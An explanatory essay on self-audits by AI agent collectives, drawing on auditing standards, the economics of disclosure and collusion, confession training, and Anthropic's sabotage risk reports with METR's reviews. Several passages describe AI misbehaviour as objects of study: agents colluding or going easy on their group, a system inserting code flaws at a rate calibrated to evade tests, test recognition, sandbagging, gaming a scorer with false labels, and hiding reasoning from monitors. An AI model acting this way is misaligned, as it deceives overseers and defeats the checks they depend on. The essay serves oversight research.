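# Can collectives of AI agents audit themselves? Self-audits, and what an independent audit requires

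## What an audit does, and what a self-audit by AI agents would be

An audit examines a system or organisation against stated claims or standards and ends in a report that other people rely on. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The company states what it earned and what it owns, an accounting firm checks the statement against the records and the rules, and investors who never see the records act on the firm's opinion. In a self-audit, the examiner belongs to the party being examined.

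AI agents are computer systems that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Companies have begun to run them in groups and to have some agents check the work of others. A self-audit is an audit of AI agents by the agents themselves, by other agents in the same group, or by the company that builds or runs them. Even a weak self-audit may help the company find mistakes, but it helps outsiders only if it would probably have revealed a fault had there been one.

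### First, second and third parties

ISO 19011, an international guideline on auditing, gives a more formal definition. As quoted by ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, an audit is a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging it against set criteria. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems across several industries and describes an audit as a comparison between a product's behaviour and clearly stated expectations. An audit therefore misses harm that those expectations do not cover. The paper cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised itself as 100 per cent accurate for all demographic groups, as measured by a civil liberties organisation's method. That figure had no bearing on the lawsuits over how the company had obtained its photographs.

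By convention, the type of audit depends on the examiner's relation to the auditee (the party under audit). When a bakery's own staff check its kitchen against its hygiene rules, that is a first-party audit. When a supermarket that buys the bakery's bread sends someone to inspect the kitchen, that is a second-party audit, because the examiner is a customer with a contract to enforce. A third-party audit comes from a body outside that contract, such as a certification company or a government food inspector. Raji and colleagues give examples of each type in AI. A developer's ethics team does first-party work, a public agency buying facial recognition may require a second-party test for bias, and the US Food and Drug Administration acts as a third party when it examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

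Hired consultants are hard to place in these categories. ANSI counts an outside consultant who acts on the organisation's behalf as a first-party auditor, because the audit serves the organisation's own purposes. Others would call the same consultant a third party. Raji and colleagues' example of a third-party audit is a 2018 study of the human rights effects of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation. Because the label doesn't specify who chose the auditor, who paid or who decided what to publish, Raji and colleagues recommend looking at the arrangements of each audit scheme. They also distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the auditee, from external oversight, by people without one.

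*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits, with deep access to non-public information, of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It argues that published information is not enough, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It also argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has gone in other industries.

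### Independence in fact and in appearance

The ISO definition requires fairly little independence. According to a note to the ISO terms that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, an auditor can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity being audited. By that standard, the bakery's bookkeeper may audit the kitchen, but the head baker may not, because the head baker is responsible for it.

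Accountants who audit public companies face a stricter test. *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in November 2000, requires auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor is objective and unbiased. Because other people can rarely observe a state of mind, the rule also considers outward circumstances. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. A hidden conflict of interest therefore counts against an auditor, but unfounded suspicion does not.

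The SEC requires even an honest auditor to appear independent, because the requirement is meant both to produce good audits and to make investors willing to rely on them. In a passage the SEC quotes, the US Supreme Court reasoned that accurate accounts are not enough, because an audit might lose its value if investors saw the auditor as the client's advocate. An honest clean report and a dishonest one can look the same to someone outside the company, who can often judge them only by the circumstances in which the auditor wrote them.

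In Britain, the *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) uses the same two ideas, which it calls "independence of mind" and "independence in appearance". In the United States, *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), written by staff of the SEC's chief accountant, restates the test and lists four warning signs: the auditor has a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, audits its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or serves as the client's advocate. A company's own safety team shows at least one of these signs, even if its members are honest.

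The SEC wrote its test for people. We can learn even less from asking about an AI auditor's state of mind, so outward facts matter more, and some of those are technical. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that an auditing agent controlled by an independent party may still run on the auditee's computers or hold the auditee's passwords. They also object that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter, and they propose a scale for control of the auditor instead. The lowest level is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the auditee pays. The highest is an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access.

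### Agents, collectives and ecosystems

Authors define "agent" differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a language model together with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and plans again. A language model that answers a single question without such a loop is not an agent in this sense. When applied to an agent, words like "plan", "notice" and "report" describe patterns in the system's outputs and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

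An agent collective is a group of agents that exchange messages or divide work, usually under one operator. The link between them can be as simple as a shared folder. The members may be copies of a single agent, each with its own task and working context. A collective can form without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board, as Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

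An agent ecosystem consists of agents from several operators that deal with one another, with no single party in charge. For example, a shopper's agent might bargain with a retailer's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where the operators have accepted common rules, such as a shared marketplace, from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. Usage varies, so the term *ecosystem* can mislead. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) uses "closed ecosystems" for groups under central control, which are collectives as defined above. The paper notes that such systems assume trust between their agents.

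The difference affects who can order an audit. The operator of a collective can, in principle, open every log and question every agent. In an ecosystem, each operator can reach only its own agents, while the fault may lie in the interactions between different operators' agents. It is also unclear who the "self" in a self-audit of an ecosystem would be.

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that deploys agents that run on it. OpenAI is both when its engineers use Codex, its coding agent. An insurer whose claims agents run on another company's model is only an operator, and it may have bought the agents from a separate supplier. The insurer can examine what its agents did with the claims, but it will usually know much less about how the developer trained the model.

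### Three cases of self-audit

When people talk about AI systems checking themselves, they may mean an agent reviewing its own work, agents in the same collective reviewing each other, or a company reviewing the agents it sells or uses. Each arrangement has different weak points.

One OpenAI team practises the first two together. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product of about a million lines of code, written entirely by Codex agents. Engineers instruct the agent that wrote a change to review it before anyone else does. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, which ICAEW defines as the threat that an accountant will not properly evaluate the results of an earlier judgement or activity. An agent that misunderstood the task while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while checking the code.

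The agent then requests reviews from other agents and revises the change until they are all satisfied. People may review it too, but the team does not require this and has shifted almost all review to agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a larger collective at the software company Cursor, with hundreds of agents working on one project. According to a note of the same title by Willison (2026), planner agents set the tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

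A second agent has an advantage as a reviewer because it starts without the first agent's line of reasoning. But ICAEW's definition of the self-review threat also covers work by another individual in the same firm, if the accountant is going to rely on that work. ICAEW also warns of a familiarity threat, in which a long or close relationship makes an accountant too accepting of someone's work. Agents in the same collective have no friendships to bias them, but they often share the same instructions, tools and underlying model. This can make them miss the same faults, and how often it does needs to be measured.

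When a company reviews its own agents, the most obvious danger is what ICAEW calls the self-interest threat. The company makes money from the agents or saves money by using them, so a bad finding is against its interests. This doesn't mean such reviews are insincere. OpenAI, for example, writes on its alignment blog that "we cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct", and an automated reviewer examines every proposed code change inside the company. But OpenAI trained that reviewer as part of the same models that write code. A company's review of its agents can thus consist largely of agents reviewing agents, which combines the weaknesses of company self-review with those of review by agents.

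Most of this is not yet auditing in the strict sense. A code review ends in a decision to accept or reject a change, and no outsider relies on it. It becomes a self-audit when the company offers the results to customers, regulators or the public as a reason for trust. A fault that the reviewers miss can then hurt people who had no part in choosing the reviewers.

The question became practical in 2026 because groups of agents quickly grew larger and more of the review became automated. Cursor's experiment with hundreds of agents dates from January. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a system for many thousands of agents that ran for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to its project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that an automated reviewer based on Claude, Anthropic's model, checks every proposed change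 to the company's code before it goes in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI development is increasingly delegated to AI systems. Programming is well ahead of other work in this respect. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that had deliberately connected agents into larger systems for anything else.

### How a fault reaches the public

Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss a purchasing agent that reads invoices, matches them and flags exceptions, with no human approval in between. Suppose such an agent starts approving some invoices twice. For anyone outside the company to learn of this from an audit, the fault must leave a usable record, a person or agent must notice it and report it, and someone must publish the report.

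Records can disappear for innocent reasons. Lopopolo's team gives each Codex task an isolated copy of the application with its own logs, and the system discards both when the task is complete. An auditor who arrives a month later will not find those logs unless somebody kept a copy. Records may also exist but be inaccessible to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

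An auditor can also miss a fault that is on record. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, it found that the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them, The Next Web reported. The share may be higher for ordinary bugs, since these had already passed whatever checks existed at the time. Sometimes the auditor does not look for the fault. For years the US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, as Raji and colleagues recount.

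An auditor can find a fault and not report it, so reporting is a separate step. An employee may keep quiet for fear of losing a job or a bonus. An AI reviewer may keep quiet without any comparable motive, for instance because its developer has set it to report only problems it rates as nearly certain, to limit false alarms for engineers.

Even when someone reports a finding, it may not get outside the company. Raji and colleagues cite press accounts that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns, and recount how Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

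A fault must pass all four steps to become public, so its chance of becoming public is no higher than its chance of passing the least likely step. Company staff, and agents working alongside the auditee, tend to have better access to the records but little say over publication. An outside auditor often has less access and more say over publication, but not always. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers who open non-public material to outsiders can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

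## When a report about oneself carries information

Suppose a company publishes a self-audit of its purchasing agent and reports that it found no double payments. How much this should reassure a reader depends on the four steps between a fault and the public. Let e be the chance that an existing fault leaves a usable record, and let c, r and u be the chances that the auditor notices it, that the auditor reports it and that someone publishes the report. The chance that the fault surfaces is then

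s = e × c × r × u

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so the formula holds even if the steps influence one another. Unremarkable values can make s very small. With e = 0.9, c = 0.5, r = 0.4 and u = 0.5, s is 0.09, so fewer than one fault in ten becomes public. If the four factors were equal, each step would have to succeed about 97 times in 100 for s to reach 0.9. Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply probabilities in a similar way, and they assume rather than measure that an internal audit team reports 60 per cent of what it finds.

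The reader also needs π, the chance of a fault before seeing any report, and f, the chance that the audit reports a fault where none exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a fault after a clean report:

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

In this example, 20 of 100 companies have the fault (π = 0.2) and the audits raise no false alarms (f = 0). If the audits catch 90 per cent of faults (s = 0.9), they expose 18 of the 20 faulty companies. The other two are among the 82 with clean reports, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. If the audits catch only 9 per cent (s = 0.09), they expose about two, and about 18 faulty companies remain among about 98 with clean reports. The chance of a fault is then still 18.5 per cent, so a reader who ignored the report would lose almost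 no information.

A single value of s can also hide large differences between faults. A company may readily publish its small mistakes but withhold one that would drive away its customers. Readers should therefore ask how likely the audit was to reveal the kind of fault they worry about.

### Why an admission usually tells more

If the report admits a fault, the chance that the fault is real is πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]. The table compares admissions with clean reports, again starting from a 20 per cent chance of a fault.

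| Surfacing probability s | False-alarm rate f | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.4% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 0 | 18.5% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 18.7% | 69% |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 20% | 20% |

In the third row the audit is poor, yet an admission raises the probability that the company has a fault from 20 to 69 per cent, while a clean report barely changes it. With a poor audit, a faulty company will usually produce a clean report, just as a sound company does. But a sound company will rarely admit to a fault it doesn't have, because the admission would harm it.

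The advantage disappears if the audit is very good. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an admission multiplies the odds of a fault by nine and a clean report divides them by nine. It also disappears if false alarms are common, as in the last row, where the audit reports a fault equally often whether or not there is one. An AI reviewer set to flag anything doubtful could come close to this behavior. Even a reliable admission is evidence only about the fault it names, and a company may admit a minor fault to seem candid about the rest.

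Of the four factors, r depends most on motives, and economists have studied it for decades. In most of their models, the person reporting chooses whatever message is best for himself. That is a reasonable approximation for a company, but a looser one for an AI agent. Training can leave an agent with a tendency to raise its score or help its group finish a task. This tendency is an agent's nearest equivalent to the interests in the models below.

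### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the recipient can't verify it. A company's bare statement that its agents are safe is cheap talk, and so is an agent's message that it has done its task correctly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

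Suppose an agent's reliability lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The customer wants to trust the agent exactly as much as it deserves, and the company wants the customer to trust it by 0.12 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the company would inflate them, so exact figures aren't credible. The company can, however, credibly report whether the agent's reliability is "below 0.26" or "above 0.26". The customer responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. If the agent's reliability is exactly 0.26, the company would like a trust level of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses. Below 0.26 the company prefers the first message and above it the second, so it has no reason to lie. The unfavourable message is much more precise, because the favourable one covers nearly three quarters of the scale.

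The number of usable messages falls as interests diverge. If the company wants 0.01 of extra trust, it can convey seven ranges, but if it wants 0.25 or more, its messages carry no information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that full honesty is possible when interests are identical, and that messages carry no information when interests are directly opposed.

These results assume that the sender knows the truth, that the receiver knows how far their interests diverge, and that both calculate well. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as senders in *Truthful AI Advisors*. Each model received the true value, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a message. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who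 knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

The models tended to be open, but a prompt could change that. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The result is some reason to expect a higher r for an AI agent than self-interest would predict. But the payoff existed only in the prompt, and the reader of a real self-audit rarely knows how large the bias is. The operator also writes the agent's prompts, which can change how open it is.

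*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and evidence that a sender can withhold but not falsify at the other. In between are senders who lose something by lying. An agent that its developer has trained not to make false statements would belong in this middle group.

### Evidence a company can withhold but not forge

In 1981, Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people may disclose verifiable evidence even when they have no duty to. For example, four operators might have agents that make errors in 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent of cases. Each has a log that proves its rate, and customers know that the logs exist. If all four kept silent, customers would assume the average, 2.5 per cent, so the two best operators do better by showing their logs. Customers then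 expect 3.5 per cent from the other two, which gives the operator with 3 per cent a reason to disclose as well. Only the worst operator stays silent, and customers can infer from this that its rate is 4 per cent.

Disclosure needs no outside auditor under these conditions, but they are demanding. Customers must be able to tell that a log is genuine and complete, disclosure must cost almost nothing, and customers must assume the worst when an operator discloses nothing. They must also know that the operator has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. He explained that investors can't be sure the manager has any news, so they can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

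The effect can be large. Suppose 100 companies run agents, 20 of them with a serious fault, and half the companies have run a test that always finds it. Of the 50 that tested, 40 publish clean results and ten hide bad ones. The 60 silent companies are these ten and the 50 that never tested, ten of which also have the fault, so a silent company has a one in three chance of being faulty. If everyone knew that all 100 had tested, only the 20 faulty companies would be silent, so silence would reveal the fault. Requiring companies to test, and to register each test before running it, would therefore make silence informative even if they didn't have to publish the results.

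Dye's problem is worse for an agent's report on its own work. If the purchasing agent doesn't mention a duplicate invoice, it may have missed the duplicate (a failure of c) or detected it and left it out (a failure of r), and a reader cannot tell which. An operator that has kept the agent's inputs can run a fresh copy of the agent on them and ask about that invoice, which is not possible with a person. The answer is imperfect evidence because the question directs the copy to the fault. An outsider can run this test only if the operator gives access to the agent and its inputs.

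### Lower penalties for owning up

Regulators often treat companies more leniently if they report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when leniency gets offenders to report. An authority examines some fraction of the population and fines the offenders it finds. An offender will come forward if the fine for reporting is no higher than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine for getting caught. With a 10 per cent chance of examination and a fine of £1 million, an offender who stays silent pays £100,000 on average, so offenders report if the reduced fine is £100,000 or less. If it is set at £100,000, offenders expect to pay the same as before, so deterrence doesn't weaken, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess.

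The incentive to confess therefore comes from the chance that someone else would find the fault. If examiners miss half the offenders they examine, the reduced fine has to drop to £50,000. If nobody examines anyone, offenders who stay silent pay no fine, so a reduced fine gives them no reason to confess. Kaplow and Shavell find that the best scheme always includes some examination. Leniency lets an outside auditor achieve more with the same effort, but it can't replace the auditor.

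A fine can't exceed what the offender owns, and the main version of their model also assumes that the offender's assets are worth at least as much as the harm done. A large developer may meet that condition for ordinary faults, though perhaps not for a catastrophe. An agent has no assets, so it can't pay a fine.

A developer can instead use training scores, marking a concealed fault down more heavily than an admitted one. The same arithmetic applies, but a developer who sets up the task may know the right answer and so be able to catch nearly every concealment. After training, an agent whose model no longer changes keeps the tendencies training gave it, and a penalty can alter them only if the developer retrains the model. The copy that made the mistake may also have finished its work before anyone finds the fault. If training has given the agents a tendency to protect their group's result,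 leniency toward a copy that admits a fault may not outweigh the loss to the group.

Rewards for confession look attractive because training scores cost a developer nothing. Kaplow and Shavell mostly set rewards aside, noting that authorities don't pay people for telling the truth. In their model, innocent people never confess, because confessing costs money. But if an admission raised an agent's score, the agent could gain by admitting to faults that didn't exist, and the false-alarm rate would rise. The developer would have to check at least a sample of the admissions.

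Kaplow and Shavell also consider why real offenders stay silent under such schemes. The discount may be too small, offenders may underestimate the risk of discovery, or they may know that discovery is unlikely in their own case. Some don't realise they have broken a rule, as when a firm doesn't know that a chemical it uses is listed as toxic. Similarly, no discount will make a company report behaviour by its agents that it hasn't recognised as a fault.

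### Auditors who can strike a deal

Even when one person checks another, the two can agree to hide a fault. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who rely on an auditor to monitor a manager. The auditor's information is imperfect, and the manager can bribe the auditor. If exposure would cost the manager £1 million, he can offer up to that sum for silence. Heavier punishment raises the bribe he can afford and the amount shareholders must spend to keep the auditor honest, so the harshest possible punishment isn't the best one.

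Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, from external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. The shareholders may use both, so that an external auditor checks the internal one. Kofman and Lawarree assume that external auditors are honest, but a real auditor whom the auditee chooses and pays may not be. They also find that auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose. An AI agent has little to lose in that sense, but reviewing its work can still be useful. Shareholders in the model can influence the manager only through his contract, whereas an operator who learns of a fault can repair, retrain or replace the agent.

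The kind of evidence also matters. According to *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999), the economist Jean Tirole showed that a supervisor who may collude is still worth employing, provided that the supervisor's information is hard and side payments are difficult to arrange. Hard information can be hidden, but others can verify it if it is revealed. A reviewing agent that must attach the relevant log entries supplies harder information than one that only returns a verdict.

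Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considered guardians who watch one another in a chain, have no ethical motives and can make private deals with their neighbours. In this model, monitoring fails unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

Two of these assumptions may not hold for AI agents. Agents usually have no money for bribes, but they may not need any. If an operator scores a whole group on how many tasks it completes, a reviewer that blocks faulty work lowers its own score, so it has a reason to let the work pass even if no one offers it a bribe. Scoring reviewers separately, on the accuracy of their findings, would remove that reason, but earlier training could still have left them with a tendency to favour the group. Strulovici also assumes that guardians lack ethical motives, which may be too pessimistic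 for agents trained to be honest. A chain of such agents could work, but outsiders would have to rely on that training.

### Planted faults

A reviewer may also fail to report because it never looked. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays Bob the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. If she pays a bonus for mismatches, he can report one every night. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

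Rahman gives a more exact version in which checking takes the monitor one unit of effort. Suppose the owner plants a fault in 5 per cent of cases. She must pay at least 20 units for each planted fault the monitor reports and about 1.05 units for each correct clean report. A monitor who always reports "clean" without looking earns one unit per case on average and spends no effort. A monitor who checks earns two units and spends one, so he does no worse, and slightly higher pay makes checking the better choice. Rarer faults require larger rewards, so if the owner plants one in 1,000 cases, she must pay at least 1,000 units for each one reported. If payments are capped, she has to plant faults more often.

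Rahman points to many real examples. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and police departments have dropped wallets with marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers handed them in. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, workers who rate image quality sometimes receive an image whose quality is already known.

An operator can also use planted faults to estimate part of the formula. If it plants 100 faults and its reviewers report 80, then c × r is about 0.8 for faults of that kind. The test doesn't measure e, because the operator made sure that the planted faults were on record, or u, because nobody had to publish anything. Estimates from small samples can be far off. Reviewers who miss one fault in ten would still find all of 30 planted faults about 4 per cent of the time. An operator also can't plant a type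 of fault that it hasn't thought of.

In some ways, this method suits an AI reviewer better than it suits Bob. An operator can test the AI thousands of times, each time on a fresh copy with no memory of the other tests. The tests can work without payments because the operator can reject or retrain a reviewer that does badly. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an AI system that nobody can punish but that cannot tell whether its current task is real or a test. In that setting, testing can expose a system whose aims conflict with the operator's and restrain one that goes undetected.

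*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through an example with 1,000 tests, in which an AI system gains from inserting security flaws into code. If it inserted them all the time, the first test would expose it. Its best strategy is to insert a flaw in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, after which it inserts ten flaws on average in real use. So the tests catch this system more often than not, and even if it passes them, it behaves well on nearly every real task.

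That result depends on the system being unable to recognise a test. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers the objection that a capable agent could always find an experiment that reveals a simulation, but argues that developers can prevent this under certain conditions. Planted faults may look artificial, or appear only in code or invoices unlike the real ones. A reviewer could then catch most of the planted faults and still miss real ones.

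Secrecy can also fail because agents communicate. Rahman concedes that his scheme is open to collusion, since a worker who knows about a planted fault can tell the monitor. If one agent in a collective inserts the faults and another looks for them, the second may learn about them through something as simple as a shared folder, which would spoil the test. The operator can avoid this by inserting the faults itself, from outside the collective.

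Who runs the tests also matters to readers outside the company. In Rahman's model, the worker can't be the one who tests the monitor, because he would pay the monitor out of his own pocket and would gain by rigging the test. Similarly, a company that plants faults for its own reviewers can choose easy faults, repeat the exercise until the score looks good and publish only the last result. The score becomes useful to outsiders if someone else chooses the faults and counts the misses.

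## What self-audits by models and developers have shown

Judging the quality of a self-audit requires comparing it with other information about the same faults. Researchers have made this comparison for AI models in tests where they could establish separately whether a model had broken a rule. For AI developers, the best material is a series of risk reports by Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed these reports with access to non-public evidence.

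### Models trained to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with the company's GPT-5 Thinking model. After answering a user, the model receives a message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. In training, a second model scored each confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

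OpenAI's scheme is more generous than the leniency that Kaplow and Shavell studied. Their offenders pay a reduced fine if they confess, whereas a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission. Rewarding admissions could encourage false ones, but OpenAI rewarded accuracy, so a model that confessed to an imaginary fault would lose points if the scoring model noticed.

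OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all answers. The share of breaches it confessed to therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 50 of every 100 answers, it confessed to about 91 per cent of its breaches, but if it did so in only ten, it confessed to 56 per cent. The tests probably produced many breaches, but the confession rate may not be the same in ordinary work, where the breaches may be of other kinds.

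*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming example to argue that a model that cheats on a task can still have reason to confess honestly. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a sham solution, so cheating earns more reward. Lying in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to do and easy to verify. If the scorer accepts such an admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

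They tested this idea on a task with a known right answer. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The scoring model was poor at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence whatever its true length. As training went on, the scorer detected fewer violations. The same weak scorer judged the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all its failures. Barak and colleagues think the scorer could easily confirm a miscount once the confession had pointed it out.

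The labels in the letter were also a kind of self-report, and they were false. The model described its sentences wrongly in the labels, where a good impression earned the reward, and correctly in the confession, where accuracy did. Operators who ask agents to grade their own work should therefore check what the agents' training rewarded. A grade that counts towards the task score is more like the labels than the confession, because the agent can earn a higher score by making a good impression.

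### What confessions leave out

According to OpenAI, most of the breaches that the model failed to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognised its mistake. Confession training therefore mainly raises r, the chance of reporting a noticed fault, and does less for c, the chance of noticing it. A purchasing agent that mistakes two copies of an invoice for two separate orders will still not confess, because it does not know it has made a mistake.

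Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a slightly improved version of the method. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely reported misbehaviour that hadn't occurred. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report the misbehaviour as a failure instead of reporting uncertainty.

The instructions for one test stated that the developer would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 per cent, which gives a model a reason to fail on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training, as fewer counted as full admissions. The researchers read them and found that in most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. An auditor would need to know the reason, because a model that lacks an ability requires a different response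 from one that conceals it.

The fixed format of confessions is another limit. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly to what the developer asks about without revealing a problem the developer hasn't thought of. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, has no fixed format and may expose more. When the researchers gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought or both, the confession was in many cases less useful than the chain of thought. However, many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not the sort of wrongdoing confessions are meant to cover.

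OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. It also ran the tests itself, although the evaluation organisation Apollo Research helped design some of them. The results are still good reason to expect more candour from a model trained this way, but outsiders learn nothing more unless the operator asks for confessions and publishes them.

### The pilot report of 2025

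In October 2025, Anthropic published its first risk report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and a review by METR. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. The reviewers read the whole report, including the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and considered the removals reasonable. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that their assessment depended on.

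One of these assumptions concerned the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still act on them. A harmless-looking chain of thought is then weak evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

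Anthropic seems not to have looked closely enough until an outsider asked, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the company had been hiding the problem. The review therefore made a fault more likely to be noticed, as well as more likely to be reported. If Anthropic had published the report without the review, readers would have seen the uncorrected version.

The correction was directly relevant to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but thought that a model might learn simple forms of misbehaviour so thoroughly in training that it could carry them out without written reasoning. The model might also recognise tests and behave better in them, which would make good test results less reassuring. Anthropic had cited trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers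 had deliberately trained into models. METR was not surprised by this, because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. It saw little evidence in the trials that the auditors would catch rare or subtle flaws.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models. It had planned to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. The review tested Anthropic's reasoning thoroughly but accepted many of the underlying facts without verifying them.

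### Right conclusions on weak evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR also thought that disclosing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic, and that the public would have learned little about the risk from them.

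METR's two major objections concerned the evidence. Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests and behaved differently in them, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. Anthropic had also done little to establish the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, relying mainly on a small staff survey. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

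Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers revealed faults in the audit. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, so staff had done a basic check of those by hand. An experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention also had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reassured METR, but the problems also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected ones in the other experiments.

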